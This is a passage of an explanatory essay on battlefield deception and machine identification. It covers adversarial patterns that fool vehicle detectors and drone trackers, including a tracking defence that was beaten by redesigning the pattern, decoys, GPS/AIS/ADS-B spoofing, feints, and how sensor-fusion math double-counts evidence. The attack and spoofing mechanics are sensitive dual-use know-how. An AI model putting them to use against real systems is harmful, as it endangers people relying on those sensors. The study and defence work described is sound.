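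A simplified classifier shows why this is so much more effective than random paint. Let its score be a weighted sum of n pixel values,

score = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ.

If a classifier's score is a weighted sum of pixel values, changing every pixel by a small amount ε in the direction that lowers the score reduces it by ε times the sum of the weights' absolute values. Random changes of the same size mostly cancel out. With 10,000 equally weighted pixels, the calculated changes shift the score 10,000 times as much as changing one pixel would, while random changes typically shift it about 100 times as much. Real networks are more complicated than a weighted sum, but they behave enough like one over small changes for the comparison to be useful.

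van Lier, den Hollander and Kuijf (2024), in *Adversarial AI image perturbation attack invariant to object scale and type*, tried the method on video of vehicles that included a T-72 tank and several Soviet-designed armoured carriers. They laid one faint pattern over the whole picture, changing no pixel by more than about 3% of the brightness range. Although they had calculated the pattern only from vehicles 1,500 metres away, it typically cut the detector's accuracy at other distances by more than 95%.

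They call this a worst case. The attacker needs full knowledge of the model and a way to insert the pattern into the camera's pictures, and they think the security of military systems makes success unlikely. They mention that an attacker could learn about the model by taking apart captured hardware. That may be easier with attack drones, which regularly fall on the opponent's side of the front, than with a warship. Even if the attacker knows the model, a pattern painted on a real vehicle also has to work despite mud, shadow and changes of angle. Similar patterns have worked on a few real objects. In 2017, researchers at MIT made a plastic turtle whose shell pattern led a program to classify it as a rifle, according to Infobae's Spanish reprint of an article from The Economist.

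### An umbrella that draws drones closer

Some of the best recent physical evidence concerns consumer drones that follow a person. In *FlyTrap*, Xie, Fakih and colleagues (2025) printed adversarial patterns on umbrellas. The drone's software draws a box around the person, and the drone keeps its distance by keeping the box the same size. A person looks half as tall at twice the distance, so if the pattern makes the software draw the box at half the correct height, the drone responds as if the person had moved away and flies closer until the box is back to its old size.

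In the first physical tests, the researchers knew the tracking software. For safety, someone carried the drone forward by hand until the tracking box returned to its original size. The drone ended up within 9 metres in every trial, close enough for a net gun, but the trials started between 6 and 12 metres away, so some were within range from the beginning. The results at half a metre, close enough to hit the drone with the umbrella, are more informative. Two patterns designed to keep shrinking the box as the drone approached brought the drone that close every time, while four patterns without this feature never did.

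The researchers then flew three commercial drones whose software they did not know, ten times each.

| Drone | Starting distance | Result |
|---|---|---|
| DJI Mini 4 Pro | 12 m | Within 9 m in 60% of flights, within 6 m in 30%, no crashes |
| DJI Neo | About 2 m | Crashed in 60% |
| HoverAir X1 | About 2 m | Crashed in 80% |

Six successes in ten flights are compatible with a true success rate from about 25% to almost 90%. Only one of the umbrellas worked on these drones, and its pattern happens to look like a standing person. The patterns that had done best against known software transferred worst to other software. On a strict measure, they averaged 53.6% against the trackers they were made for and 4.0% against others.

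Defences went through the same kind of cycle as the striped trucks. A program that checks whether the box moves like a pedestrian raised an alarm in 60.7% of cases, but in only 2.8% after Xie and colleagues redesigned the pattern with such checks in mind.

These results show that a printed object can control a drone outdoors, even when the object's designers have never seen the drone's software. They apply only partly to military drones. The tests took place at short range, in good light, with a cooperative target facing the drone. The software was following a person someone had already selected, so it did not have to decide who was friendly. An attack drone that locks onto a chosen truck does a similar job in its last seconds of flight, but pulling it closer would not protect the truck. The crew would need a pattern that makes the drone lose the truck or steer wide of it, and these flights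 did not test one.

In a survey of 200 Americans shown pictures of the umbrellas, only 5.9% found the pattern suspicious and about 13% found it eye-catching. The respondents had no reason to expect an attack on a drone, however, and a sentry who had heard about the umbrellas would be more suspicious of them.

### What deceives people

Visual disguises fool people too. Ryan and Singer (2025), in *The Future of Deception in War*, distinguish deception that makes the situation more ambiguous from deception that makes a wrong answer more attractive. This roughly matches Whaley's division between hiding what is real and showing what is false, because a camouflage net mostly leaves an observer unsure, while a good decoy makes the observer confident in a wrong answer.

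Ukraine has used wooden copies of HIMARS, an American rocket launcher, as decoys. Ukrainian officials told The Washington Post in 2022 that Russian drones had filmed the copies and that Russian ships had then fired at least ten cruise missiles at them. The claim comes from an interested party, but the method is plausible because Russian crews badly wanted to find these launchers. NATO doctrine, as Ryan and Singer summarise it, advises planners to reinforce what an opponent already believes, because that is easier than changing a belief.

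Suppose an attacker faces 5 real launchers and 20 wooden copies and can't tell them apart. Only one missile in five will hit a real launcher. If destroying a launcher is worth five missiles to the attacker, firing at everything that looks like one breaks even. With the judge from the earlier examples, who recognises 90% of real launchers and mistakes 10% of copies for real ones, the attacker would fire at 4.5 real launchers and 2 copies on average. About 69% of the missiles would then go to real launchers, and the rest would be wasted on copies.

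A classifier trained on real launchers has no obvious advantage in spotting a copy, because the copy has the shape and colours the classifier learned to recognise. Retraining is also harder than with stripes, because a good copy differs from a real launcher only in small details that may not be visible at a distance. The launcher's behaviour and data from other sensors are better clues.

Painted silhouettes are cheaper still. RFE/RL reports that Russia has painted outlines of aircraft and submarines on its bases to lure missiles onto empty concrete. A flat outline casts no shadow, so an analyst who compares pictures taken at different hours has a good chance of spotting the fake. A missile that matches a single overhead view against a stored picture has much less information for detecting the fake, unless its designers included the shadow in that picture.

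Unlike all of these, First World War dazzle paint was meant to make a ship's course and speed hard to judge. The British artist Norman Wilkinson devised it in 1917 to protect ships from German submarines. A submarine commander could usually tell that he was looking at a ship, but he had to estimate its course and speed through a periscope and aim at where the ship would be when the torpedo arrived. The paint could therefore work by causing a small error in his estimate. If a torpedo takes 80 seconds to reach a 120-metre ship crossing its path, and the commander aims at the middle, misjudging the ship's speed by about 1.5 knots is enough for a miss.

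How often they did so is uncertain. In 1919 Leo Blodgett, a student at MIT, had people judge the headings of painted model ships through a periscope, and their errors were large. Timothy Meese and Samantha Strong, vision researchers at Aston University, re-examined his results in 2025. They concluded that much of the error arose because people tend to see a distant ship as sailing along the horizon, whether or not it has dazzle paint. The paint also had an effect, but a smaller one. For a century, then, people had judged dazzle paint, the famous precedent for the striped trucks, without a proper comparison with plain ships.

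### Who is fooled, and for how long

The evidence on these disguises varies widely in quality. Only the trials with foliage, netting and printed patterns give success rates for machines, and none of them tested soldiers on the same objects.

| Disguise | Effect on people | Effect on a trained classifier | Cost to the user |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zebra stripes | Probably little, by expert opinion | Unmeasured, perhaps large until retraining | Paint and labour, and a more conspicuous truck |
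| Tyres on wings | Little, since people can see what they are | Many models have difficulty, according to Moore | Old tyres, and a delay before take-off |
| Calculated pattern | Looks odd but need not seem suspicious | Strong against a known model, often weak against others | A copy of the model or a lucky match, and printing |
| Foliage and netting | Slows search and recognition | Lowers accuracy, partly recoverable by retraining | Cheap, but the crew must refit it after moving |
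| Wooden or inflatable copy | Can be strong at a distance | Probably strong at a distance | A small fraction of the price of the real weapon |
| Dazzle on a ship | Some error in course and speed | Probably little if software measures position over time | Paint and careful design |

Dazzle comes closest to fooling only people. Other disguises work better on people than on machines because people get tired. Van Lier and colleagues describe searching camera feeds for possible targets as tedious and exhausting, and an operator who has watched empty fields for three hours may miss a vehicle under a net.

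Stripes and tyres seem to fool mainly machines, but researchers are trying to remove this human advantage. *Structured Adversarial Camouflage via Voronoi Diagrams* (2026) restricts calculated patterns to colours like those of ordinary camouflage. Its tests used only images, and it does not claim that the patterns would hide anyone in the field. *In-the-Wild Camouflage Attack on Vehicle Detectors through Controllable Image Editing* (2026) describes patterns that copy their surroundings. Participants judged them stealthier than earlier patterns made to defeat detectors, but this was an easy comparison because many of the earlier ones were garish. These tests also used edited pictures of vehicles.

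Ordinary camouflage seems to affect people and models similarly. The pictures in which people take longest to find a hidden object tend to be the ones in which a detector is least confident. The two differ more when an object is plainly visible but looks strange. In a comparison first released in 2024, Netta Ollikka and colleagues showed people and models everyday objects in unusual poses, such as upside down. People did better than nearly all the models, but Google's Gemini 1.5 also did very well. When the researchers showed each picture only briefly, people fell to the level of the ordinary networks.

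Those models are now several generations old, and newer ones may have closed more of the gap. The result on viewing time matters more for combat, because people recognise strange objects partly by looking at them for longer, and an operator supervising several attack drones may have only a second or two for each picture. People who claim that anyone can see through a disguise have usually studied a photograph of it with no time limit.

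Once people know about a new disguise, they adapt to it faster than a classifier does. A commander can radio that the Russians have painted stripes on their trucks, and every operator who hears it can use that information on the next truck without having seen an example. A classifier needs real or artificial pictures, retraining and testing, and the new version must then be installed on the drones. After that, every updated drone has the correction, while a human crew that rotates home takes its experience with it. Infobae reports that people still fly most combat drones, but Ukraine aims to build 10 million drones this year, and software will do more of the work as the number of drones grows.

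Decoys are an exception to this quick recovery, because knowing that they exist does not tell anyone which launchers are wooden. If a Russian crew learns that four in five launchers are copies, it has good reason to hold fire when it sees the next one, but one time in five it will be sparing a real launcher.

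## False signals and staged behaviour

A physical decoy, such as a wooden rocket launcher, has to be built and parked where a drone will film it. Faking a ship may take only a radio message, and an army can suggest a false intention by sending vehicles down the wrong road. Better shape recognition is little help against these last two deceptions, because they rely on the identity an object transmits or on what its movements seem to mean.

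### How to falsify a signal

Large ships broadcast their identity, position, course and speed through the Automatic Identification System (AIS), which exists mainly to prevent collisions. Ordinary AIS messages carry no proof of who sent them. Anyone with a suitable transmitter can invent a ship or use a real ship's identity number. Crews also enter some details, such as the destination, by hand. Even a transponder that works correctly will broadcast a false position if someone sends fake signals to the satellite receiver that supplies its position.

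A satellite receiver works out its position from the arrival times of signals from several satellites. Radio waves travel 300 metres in a microsecond, so a signal that arrives a microsecond late makes the satellite seem 300 metres further away. A spoofer sends imitations that are slightly stronger than the faint originals and timed to give a false position. A jammer only drowns out the originals. The American military encrypts its own GPS signals, but the civil ones carry no authentication. Europe's Galileo system has offered digital signatures on its public navigation messages since 2025. The signatures help only receivers that check them, and an attacker can still record genuine signals and rebroadcast them late.

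*Electronic Fog of War* (Schuler, 2026) describes how interference in March made ships off the United Arab Emirates appear to sail in straight lines towards the Strait of Hormuz. The ship-tracking company MarineTraffic could tell that the tracks were false partly because they did not match the ships' reported headings. A ship's heading normally comes from its compass, which satellite spoofing does not affect. *Ship captains told to refresh navigation skills as Iran steps up jamming* (Harding, 2026) reports that by November jamming was disrupting navigation on up to 1,000 ships a day near the strait, and shipping companies were retraining crews in traditional methods.

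Some of the interference probably came from the states under attack. Rigzone's *Ship Signals Erratic as Hormuz Tensions Escalate* reports that in May about 120 ships appeared in a circle inland from Abu Dhabi, apparently moving at nearly 50 knots. An analyst thought that the Emirates and other Gulf states had likely switched on electronic defences after Iranian attacks. An impossible position is therefore good evidence of interference, but it does little to show that the ship is hostile. A silent transponder is also poor evidence of hostility, since captains were turning theirs off to avoid becoming targets.

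A radar echo has no sender to authenticate, so a jammer can imitate one by recording the radar's pulse and returning a copy after a delay. The radar calculates distance from the time its pulse takes to return, so each microsecond of delay adds 150 metres to the apparent distance. Shifting the copy's frequency slightly imitates movement. If designers make the radar vary its pulses unpredictably, the jammer has to wait for each pulse before copying it and can't easily create a false target closer to the radar than itself.

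Military IFF is the best protected of the signals that identify aircraft. An enemy can forge a reply in Mode 5, the newest IFF mode, only with the cryptographic keys or captured equipment that still has them loaded. Civil aircraft broadcast their position and a unique 24-bit address through ADS-B. UK Defence Journal points out that ADS-B has no authentication, so a crew whose transponder accepts manual input can send another aircraft's address.

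A Chinese military drone appears to have repeatedly flown under the transponder addresses of other aircraft. NDTV's *How China Is Masking Drone Flights In Potential Taiwan Rehearsal*, a Reuters report, describes at least 23 such flights since August 2025, many over the South China Sea. The drone mostly used the address of a Belarusian cargo jet and sometimes that of a British Typhoon fighter. On one flight, the real cargo jet took off near Belarus while the drone was using its address. The drone also flew star and hourglass patterns for hours, which a cargo jet has no reason to do. Diplomats and analysts thought the trick was unlikely to fully deceive military radars, but said it could waste a defender's time in a conflict.

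### A tanker called "Line Breaker"

In November 2026 an Iranian supertanker named Khat Shekan, or "Line Breaker", appeared on some ship-tracking platforms, apparently leaving the Persian Gulf. Its signals soon placed it beyond the American naval blockade, which would have been the first such crossing since the blockade resumed in July. gCaptain's *Fake Iran Tanker Highlights Uncertainty Around Hormuz Traffic* (2026), a Bloomberg report, explains why analysts thought the position was very likely fake and the ship might not exist. It had no International Maritime Organization number, which a vessel keeps for its whole working life, and no record of earlier voyages. Several other tracking services did not list it. In a post reproduced by the Greek news site Proto Thema, MarineTraffic said its latest satellite pictures showed no matching vessel at the reported position.

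Some social media accounts had already announced Iran's first attempt to break the blockade. One cited the ship's reported draught of 22.5 metres as evidence, but whoever invented the ship could also have chosen that figure, so it was not independent evidence that the ship existed. Analysts suspected that Tehran was using the signals to show that it could disrupt the oil trade, though the report does not establish who sent them.

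Most of the checks that exposed the tanker were database searches, which a program could run on every ship in seconds. A person might also find the name suspiciously apt, since Iran had repeatedly vowed to break the blockade. But a government that really sent a tanker through as a challenge might choose the same name, so the name is weak evidence of a forgery. A more careful forger could have passed several of the database checks by using a real ship's identity. Before the war, some tankers carrying sanctioned Iranian oil used the identities of scrapped ships.

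### What a friendly reply is worth

The possibility of spoofing weakens evidence even when nobody is spoofing, because the defender has to allow for it. Suppose, leaving neutral traffic aside, that 95% of friends and 1% of enemies give a friendly reply to a challenge. A reply then favours "friend" by 95 to 1. If enemies can produce the reply 20% of the time, the ratio falls to 95 to 20, which is less than 5 to 1.

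| Share of enemies giving a friendly reply | A reply favours "friend" by | Silence favours "enemy" by |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 95 to 1 | 19.8 to 1 |
| 5% | 19 to 1 | 19 to 1 |
| 20% | 4.75 to 1 | 16 to 1 |
| 50% | 1.9 to 1 | 10 to 1 |
| 95% | 1 to 1 | 1 to 1 |

If half of all tracks are enemies, enemies make up about 1% of the tracks that reply in the first row and 17% in the third. Silence loses much less of its value as evidence, because most enemies in the third row still can't reply. A defender who learns that the enemy has captured a few transponders should therefore become much more suspicious of tracks that reply, but only slightly less suspicious of tracks that don't.

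Economists and biologists have studied the general problem in signalling theory. In 1973 the economist Michael Spence showed that employers could infer something about ability from a degree even if the student learned nothing useful, provided that less able people found it harder to get. A signal that is equally hard for everyone to send, and benefits everyone equally, can't separate them, however hard it is. As a rule of thumb, a cue is more valuable the harder it is for an enemy to fake. IFF works because a friend with the key can reply almost effortlessly, while an enemy without it would find the reply very hard to fake.

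The text that some ships near Hormuz entered in the AIS destination field was worth very little as evidence, because any crew can type the same words. Pole Star Global, a ship-tracking company, gives the example "China Owner and All Crew" in its press release *The Strait of Hormuz Has Become a Digital Minefield* and interprets it as a plea not to shoot. Physical deception usually takes more effort. Kott, Buchler and Schaefer (2015) write in *Kinetic and Cyber* that deception requires substantial planning and resources on a physical battlefield but little of either in computer networks. AIS and ADS-B have made some deception by ships and aircraft similarly easy.

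Whether an enemy bothers to fake a cue also depends on how much the defender relies on it. Faking pays when

r × B > C,

where r is the probability that the defender accepts the cue without further checks, B is what acceptance is worth to the enemy, and C is the cost of the fake. If C is a quarter of B, faking pays once the defender accepts the cue more than one time in four.

While nobody relies on a cue, r is zero and enemies have no reason to fake it, so records from that period will show it to be reliable. Those records no longer apply once a defender starts relying on the cue and the enemy finds out. The defender can keep the cue secret for a while, or lower r by checking some of the replies at random. A program can easily choose replies at random, but people find this hard because their choices tend to fall into patterns.

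### Feints and borrowed routines

No cryptographic key can authenticate a movement. HMS Gloucester shot down the Silkworm missile in 1991 during a feint in which American helicopters flew towards the Kuwaiti coast and turned back. The feint was meant to suggest a Marine landing while the main attack went overland. Iraq kept several divisions on the coast, though they were already there and might have stayed anyway. The ships and helicopters were at real risk, as the missile showed, and that risk helped make the threat believable. Under the rule above, a defender who sees a possible attack should ask how much the enemy has committed that he could not easily take back.

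Egypt relied on repetition to deceive Israel before attacking in October 1973. Its army held one exercise after another near the Suez Canal, and in the spring Israel had made costly preparations for an attack that did not come. A program that learned from such a record would also have come to rate an attack as unlikely. After 20 harmless exercises, a standard formula for estimating a probability from a short record gives (0 + 1)/(20 + 2), or about 5%, for an attack during the next one. The formula treats the exercises as independent evidence of whether an exercise will lead to an attack, but the enemy chose to hold all of them.

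Attackers can also imitate civilian patterns of movement, as Iraqi pilots did when they followed air routes. Airliners fly high on a steady course anyway, but an attacker who does so gives up the chance to hide below the radar and stays in view for longer. Flying this way is therefore still some evidence of a civil flight, but much weaker evidence than if attackers never did it.

### Why a first hypothesis survives

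CIA veteran Richards Heuer gave the best-known account of why such deceptions work in *Psychology of Intelligence Analysis* (1999). People form an impression quickly, on little evidence, and then fit later information into it. Heuer cites an experiment in which people watched a blurred picture come into focus. Those who started with a blurrier picture needed it to become clearer before they could recognise it, apparently because they had made early guesses and held on to them. An analyst who has followed a crisis since the first fragmentary reports is in the same position, and a colleague who sees all the evidence at once may understand it sooner.

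A deceiver can gain a lot by getting a false signal to the observer first. Once an observer believes that the enemy will attack in the north, an empty road in the south seems to confirm it, and heavy traffic there does too if the observer decides it is a diversion.

Heuer's remedy was a procedure called analysis of competing hypotheses. The analyst lists all the reasonable explanations, including deception, and checks how well each piece of evidence fits each one. Evidence that fits every explanation equally well does not help the analyst choose between them, however striking it is. The analyst tries to disprove the explanations and provisionally keeps the one with the least evidence against it. Later, the analyst considers how the conclusion would change if a few crucial items were wrong or planted. Heuer also warned against dropping deception from the list just because there is no sign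 of it, since a good deception leaves few signs.

Suspicion can also distort judgement. In a 1981 article on deception, Heuer argued that analysts who are generally alert to deception may trust all their evidence less and fall back on what they already believed. Anyone who suspects deception can dismiss an unwelcome report as a plant. In a study published in 2019, Mandeep Dhami, Ian Belton and David Mandel tested a formal procedure, analysis of competing hypotheses, on 50 British intelligence analysts. It gave no clear protection against favouring the first hypothesis and may have made judgements less consistent. It also takes much longer than the three minutes and 40 seconds that the captain of the USS Vincennes had.

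### Putting "this cue was planted" into a program

A program can apply Heuer's idea in a fraction of a second, if someone has given it the right hypotheses. Suppose an enemy is equally likely to attack in the north or in the south, and a defender sees a large column driving north. Such a column appears in 80% of real northern attacks. An enemy who is going to attack in the south plans a northern feint half the time, and the column then appears in 80% of cases as well. Without a feint, it appears by chance in 5%. The defender next looks for supply lorries behind the column and finds none. That happens in 30% of real attacks and 90% of feints, because lorries full of fuel and ammunition are expensive to spare for show. (For a chance column, take 50%.)

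| Hypothesis | At the start | After seeing the column | After finding no lorries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attack in the north | 50% | 65% | 39% |
| Attack in the south, feint in the north | 25% | 33% | 59% |
| Attack in the south, no feint | 25% | 2% | 2% |

The missing lorries help distinguish an attack from a feint, but the column doesn't, since both produce it equally often. A program without the feint hypothesis, starting from even odds between north and south, would put the probability of a northern attack at 94% after the column is seen and still at 91% after no lorries are found. A machine can therefore allow for the possibility that a cue was planted, without favouring its first answer. But a person has to supply the feint hypothesis, or a way of generating it, and the guess that this enemy feints half the time.

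Users may find it hard to notice that a program ignores deception. *Toward a Research Agenda in Adversarial Reasoning* (Kott and Ownby, 2015) describes CADET, a program that turned an American commander's outline into a detailed battle plan. Nine officers graded plans for five scenarios without knowing whether officers or the program had written them. On a ten-point scale, CADET averaged 4.2 and the human planners 4.4, an insignificant difference, and the judges never felt that the program was neglecting the enemy. Yet CADET did not reason about deception or concealment, and Kott and Ownby call its apparent foresight largely an illusion.

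Its successor at DARPA was RAID (Real-time Adversarial Intelligence and Decision-making). One of RAID's two main parts looked for deception, partly by weighing what the enemy would give up to attempt a trick against what it would gain if the trick worked. The rule about fakeable cues rests on the same reasoning, which RAID applied to one suspicious movement at a time.

### Nine feints

*Reading the Mind of the Enemy* (Ownby and Kott, 2006) reports two experiments from 2005 that compared the RAID software with a staff of four experienced people, two specialising in operations and two in intelligence. Each computer war game lasted about two hours and took place in a square kilometre of a simulated city. A human commander led 18 infantry teams and five armoured vehicles against 20 insurgent teams controlled by five experienced war-gamers. The commander played each scenario twice, several days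 apart, once with advice from the staff and once with advice from the software. The insurgent players did not know which source of advice he was using.

Comparing the software with a human staff was sensible. *Approaches to Validation of Information Fusion Systems* (Kott and Milks, 2016) argues that a program's errors depend on the enemy's skill at deception and the quality of the incoming reports, as well as on the program itself. A poor program can look good against a clumsy enemy. Comparing its errors with those of people facing the same enemy removes much of this problem.

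The insurgent players attempted nine feints. RAID identified four and the staff identified three, which Ownby and Kott acknowledge is not a statistically significant difference. RAID's result is compatible with a true success rate from about 14% to 79%, and the staff's with a rate from about 7% to 70%. If the true rates were 44% and 33%, a trial would need around 300 feints each for RAID and the staff to have a good chance of showing the difference.

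Ownby and Kott also do not report how many false alarms there were, so the four hits cannot establish that RAID could distinguish feints from genuine manoeuvres. The staff and the software advised the commander in separate games, and the paper does not make clear whether they judged the same nine feints.

The setting was also far easier than combat in one respect, because both sides knew the location, strength and movement of every unit, "much like a chess game". Only intentions were secret. Even so, the staff and the software each missed more than half of the feints. A real feint usually depends on the defender not seeing the main force, so we cannot assume that either success rate would carry over to a real battle.

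RAID's advantage was clearer in tasks that rewarded steady attention. The staff's average error in predicting where enemy teams would go was twice as large as RAID's. RAID also identified demoralised enemy teams 10 to 15 minutes earlier. Participants said it kept track of every team and was not distracted by single events. The commander's overall results were only slightly better with RAID, averaging 75.5 against 72.3 without it in the second experiment's nine pairs of games. Both of the paper's authors worked on the programme, so an independent trial would carry more weight.

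Kott and Milks describe a more realistic design for the programme's experiments, in which enemy fighters could hide and the commander might start with accurate positions for only about 20% of them. The staff and the software then had to estimate where the rest were. This tests judgement under concealment better, but finding hidden fighters is a different task from recognising that visible ones are bluffing.

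No newer public trial seems to have compared people and software at spotting battlefield feints, although armed forces may have run some in secret. The nearest recent work concerns Diplomacy, a board game in which players negotiate alliances and often betray them. *Should I Trust You?* (2025) presents a program that looks for a "bait" to attract the victim, a "switch" that would then hurt them, and an "edge" for the deceiver. It flags any offer that might be deceptive and leaves the player to reconsider it, so its designers accept more false alarms to miss fewer lies. Some of the test messages came from a 2020 study by Denis Peskov and colleagues, whose program predicted lies nearly as well as the players who received them. Players in that study told the researchers which of their own messages were lies, and such records hardly exist for real feints.

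## What combining sensors can and cannot settle

People identified the Iranian tanker as fake by comparing its radio signal with other evidence, including satellite pictures that showed no matching ship. Sensor fusion makes such comparisons routine by combining reports from several sensors into one judgement about one object. A fusion program, or a crew working by hand, must match the reports that concern the same object and then work out what they mean together. Either step can go wrong even when every sensor is working properly.

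### Matching reports to tracks

A radar measures position with some error, and objects move between measurements. When a new report arrives, a tracking program therefore predicts where each existing track should be and checks how far the report lies from each prediction. It measures the gap in standard deviations, because 500 metres is a lot for an accurate radar and very little for a poor one. In two dimensions, with independent errors in x and y,

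d² = (Δx/σx)² + (Δy/σy)².

A program that accepts any report with d² below 9.2 will accept 99% of the reports that belong to a track. In a crowded sky, however, one report may fall within that limit for several tracks.

Suppose a friendly and an enemy aircraft are flying side by side, 2 kilometres apart and 100 kilometres from a ship. The friend replies correctly to an IFF challenge. The ship measures the direction of the reply with a typical error of one degree, or about 1.7 kilometres at that distance. If the program assigns the reply to the track nearer that direction, it will assign it to the enemy 28% of the time. The enemy is then labelled friendly, and the friend appears not to have replied.

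This also limits how strongly the reply counts as evidence. Even if no enemy could forge one, the reply in this example would favour "friend" by only about 2.5 to 1 (72% to 28%). At 25 kilometres, where a one-degree error is only about 440 metres, the program makes the wrong match about 1% of the time, so the ratio rises to about 90 to 1. Better encryption would not change either ratio. An operator on the USS Vincennes may have made this kind of error by attaching a real military transponder reply to the wrong aircraft.

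A program that matches sensor reports to tracks can postpone the choice by keeping several possible matchings and seeing which one later reports fit best. But ten reports and ten tracks allow 3.6 million one-to-one matchings, so the program has to delete all but the most probable ones. If it deletes the right one, it may not be able to recover it from later reports. It can also swap the labels of two aircraft whose paths cross. Intelligence analysts face the same problem when they decide whether a lorry in a photograph is the one an informant described, and they usually have no figure for how often such matches are wrong.

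### Three reports or one

Now suppose the matching is correct and 5% of the objects in the area are hostile, so the initial odds that an object is hostile are 1 to 19. A camera, a radar and a listening post each report "hostile", and each is four times as likely to do so when the object is hostile as when it is not. If their errors are independent, the ratios multiply to 4 × 4 × 4 = 64. The odds become 64 to 19, which is a 77% probability that the object is hostile.

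But perhaps all three are responding to one feature, such as a dummy radar mast that the camera sees, the radar detects and the listening post hears transmitting. The three reports then count as one piece of evidence, so the odds are 4 to 19 and the probability is 17%. This still assumes that hostile vehicles are four times as likely as harmless ones to carry such a mast. If both carried them equally often, the probability would stay at 5%.

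Usually nobody knows whether the sensors' reports share a cause. Suppose each of three sensors reports "hostile" for 80% of hostile objects and 20% of others. With some probability, a common cause makes all three give the same report, and otherwise their errors are independent.

| Chance of a common cause | Combined ratio when all three report "hostile" | Probability of a hostile object |
|---|---|---|
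| 0% | 64 | 77% |
| 10% | 19.9 | 51% |
| 50% | 6.3 | 25% |
| 100% | 4 | 17% |

A one-in-ten chance of a common cause is enough to reduce 77% to about even odds. More agreement can lower the probability further. With the same one-in-ten chance, ten unanimous reports give a ratio of only 8.8 and a probability of 32%. Ten independent sensors would rarely all agree, even about a hostile object, so a common cause becomes the more likely explanation. Lachlan Gunn and colleagues described this effect in 2016, using police identity parades as one example. A program that assumes independence would multiply ten ratios of 4 and give a probability of almost 100%.

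Networks can create the same problem without any action by an opponent. Suppose two ships each have one report about a track, with a likelihood ratio of 4 to 1. Together the reports give a ratio of 16 to 1 and a probability of 46%. Ship A sends its ratio to ship B, which multiplies it by its own and sends back 16. If ship A treats this as new evidence, it multiplies by its own ratio again and gets 64, which raises the probability to 77%. Ship A sends this to ship B, which multiplies it by the 16 it already had and gets 1,024, or a probability of 98%, even though neither ship has observed the object again.

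One remedy is to give every measurement an identifier, so that a receiver can discard a report it has already counted. This works only if everyone who passes the report on keeps the identifier, and written summaries often omit it. Another remedy is to combine reports without assuming they are independent. In 1997 Simon Julier and Jeffrey Uhlmann published a method for combining estimates of position when nobody knows how much information they share. An equivalent for identities takes a weighted geometric average of the ratios instead of multiplying them. Two ratios of 4 then give 4, however often the reports circulate in the network. The drawback is that an independent second look with the same ratio also adds nothing.

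A third approach relies on the operator to recognise when two reports rest on the same observations, for example when two intelligence reports quote one source. *A Target Classification Decision Aid* (Mansell, 2013) describes Horizon, a 1990s prototype for submarine sonar teams whose main method of combining reports assumes that people can do this. Mansell takes successful applications of the theory behind this method elsewhere as a sign that people do spot such overlaps, or that the ones they miss matter little.

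Experiments give less reason for confidence that people will allow for overlap between sources. In a 2019 study, the economists Benjamin Enke and Florian Zimmermann asked people to estimate an unknown number from several computer-generated clues. In one version, the instructions explained that the other clues already included one computer's figure. Many participants still treated the clues as independent, although most could do the arithmetic needed to remove the overlap. In the same year, Sami Yousif, Rosie Aboody and Frank Keil found that people were about as confident in a claim when several articles relied on one source as when the articles relied on different ones.

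These participants were not sonar operators, and an experienced team may do better. Enke and Zimmermann also found that drawing attention to the overlap improved people's estimates considerably. That is a good reason to display each report's origin next to its content, which a program can do if the network has preserved the origin.

### Belief in a set of possibilities

In ordinary probability, a judge must divide the total probability among the individual possibilities, even when the evidence does not distinguish between some of them. For example, IFF silence counts against "friend" but does little to separate neutral from hostile. Dempster–Shafer theory, which Arthur Dempster began in the 1960s and Glenn Shafer developed in a 1976 book, lets a source assign belief to a set such as {neutral, hostile} without dividing that belief between its members.

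Each source distributes a total of 1, called its mass, over sets of possibilities. Mass on the full set means "I don't know". Two numbers then describe any answer A:

belief in A = total mass on sets that lie wholly within A

plausibility of A = total mass on sets that have anything in common with A.

The gap between belief and plausibility shows how much the evidence leaves undecided. Suppose IFF silence assigns a mass of 0.6 to {neutral, hostile} and 0.4 to the full set {friend, neutral, hostile}, while the track's behaviour assigns 0.5 to {hostile} and 0.5 to the full set. Dempster's rule multiplies the masses of each pair of sets and gives the product to whatever the two sets have in common. The result is 0.5 on {hostile}, 0.3 on {neutral, hostile} and 0.2 on the full set. "Hostile" has a belief of 0.5 and a plausibility of 1, so none of the evidence counts against it. "Friend" has a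 belief of 0 and a plausibility of 0.2.

This suits sonar teams because their clues come at different levels of detail. Counting a submarine's diesel engines narrows down its class, which in turn narrows down its nationality. Horizon's database links the Oberon class to both Australia and Canada, so evidence for an Oberon supports the set {Australia, Canada}, and nobody has to guess how to split that support between the two countries. Mansell chose the theory for this convenience, but accepts that ordinary probability can also represent uncertainty very well.

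Dempster-Shafer theory does not solve double counting, because Dempster's rule also assumes independent sources. A report worth 4 to 1 corresponds to a mass of 0.75 on {hostile} and 0.25 on the full set. Counting that report three times raises the belief in {hostile} from 75% to 98%. Both figures are so high because they leave out the 5% base rate. With the base rate included as another source, Dempster's rule gives 17% for one report and 77% for three, the same as Bayes' rule.

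### Zadeh's objection

When two sources put mass on sets that share no members, Dempster's rule discards the product of those masses. If the discarded products total K, the rule multiplies the remaining products by 1/(1 − K) so that they add up to 1 again.

Lotfi Zadeh, the founder of fuzzy logic, showed that Dempster's rule for combining evidence can give complete certainty to an answer that both sources rated almost impossible. His example used two doctors, but the same problem can arise when identifying aircraft. Suppose one source assigns 99% to a fighter and 1% to a missile, while another assigns 99% to an airliner and 1% to a missile. Only the missile has support from both sources, and the product of their probabilities for it is 0.01 × 0.01 = 0.0001. The rule discards the other 0.9999 and scales 0.0001 up to 1, which makes the combined probability of a missile 100%.

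One reply is that the rule's result follows from its inputs. The first source assigned zero to an airliner, and the second assigned zero to a fighter. If both are completely reliable, only a missile remains, and Bayes' rule gives the same answer from the same numbers. On this view the error lies in the zeros, which no real sensor can justify. The reply is mathematically correct, but it relies on whoever enters the numbers to avoid zeros, which are easy to enter by accident.

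Discounting a source moves part of its mass to the full set, which removes its zeros. Horizon can do this automatically, moving none of the mass for a source that the operator rates "certain", 20% for "probable" and 40% for "possible". With a discount of 20%, the missile's share in Zadeh's case falls from 100% to about 1%. The fighter and the airliner get 44% each, and 11% stays on the full set. Even a discount of 1% would cut the missile's share to 1.5%. But a source rated "certain" keeps its zeros, and Mansell reports a debate about giving such sources a small discount too, perhaps 5%.

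Discounting also weakens good evidence. Mansell suggests that operators could learn to rerun the calculation without the discount when the result is inconclusive. This is risky because it removes the caution when the evidence is weakest.

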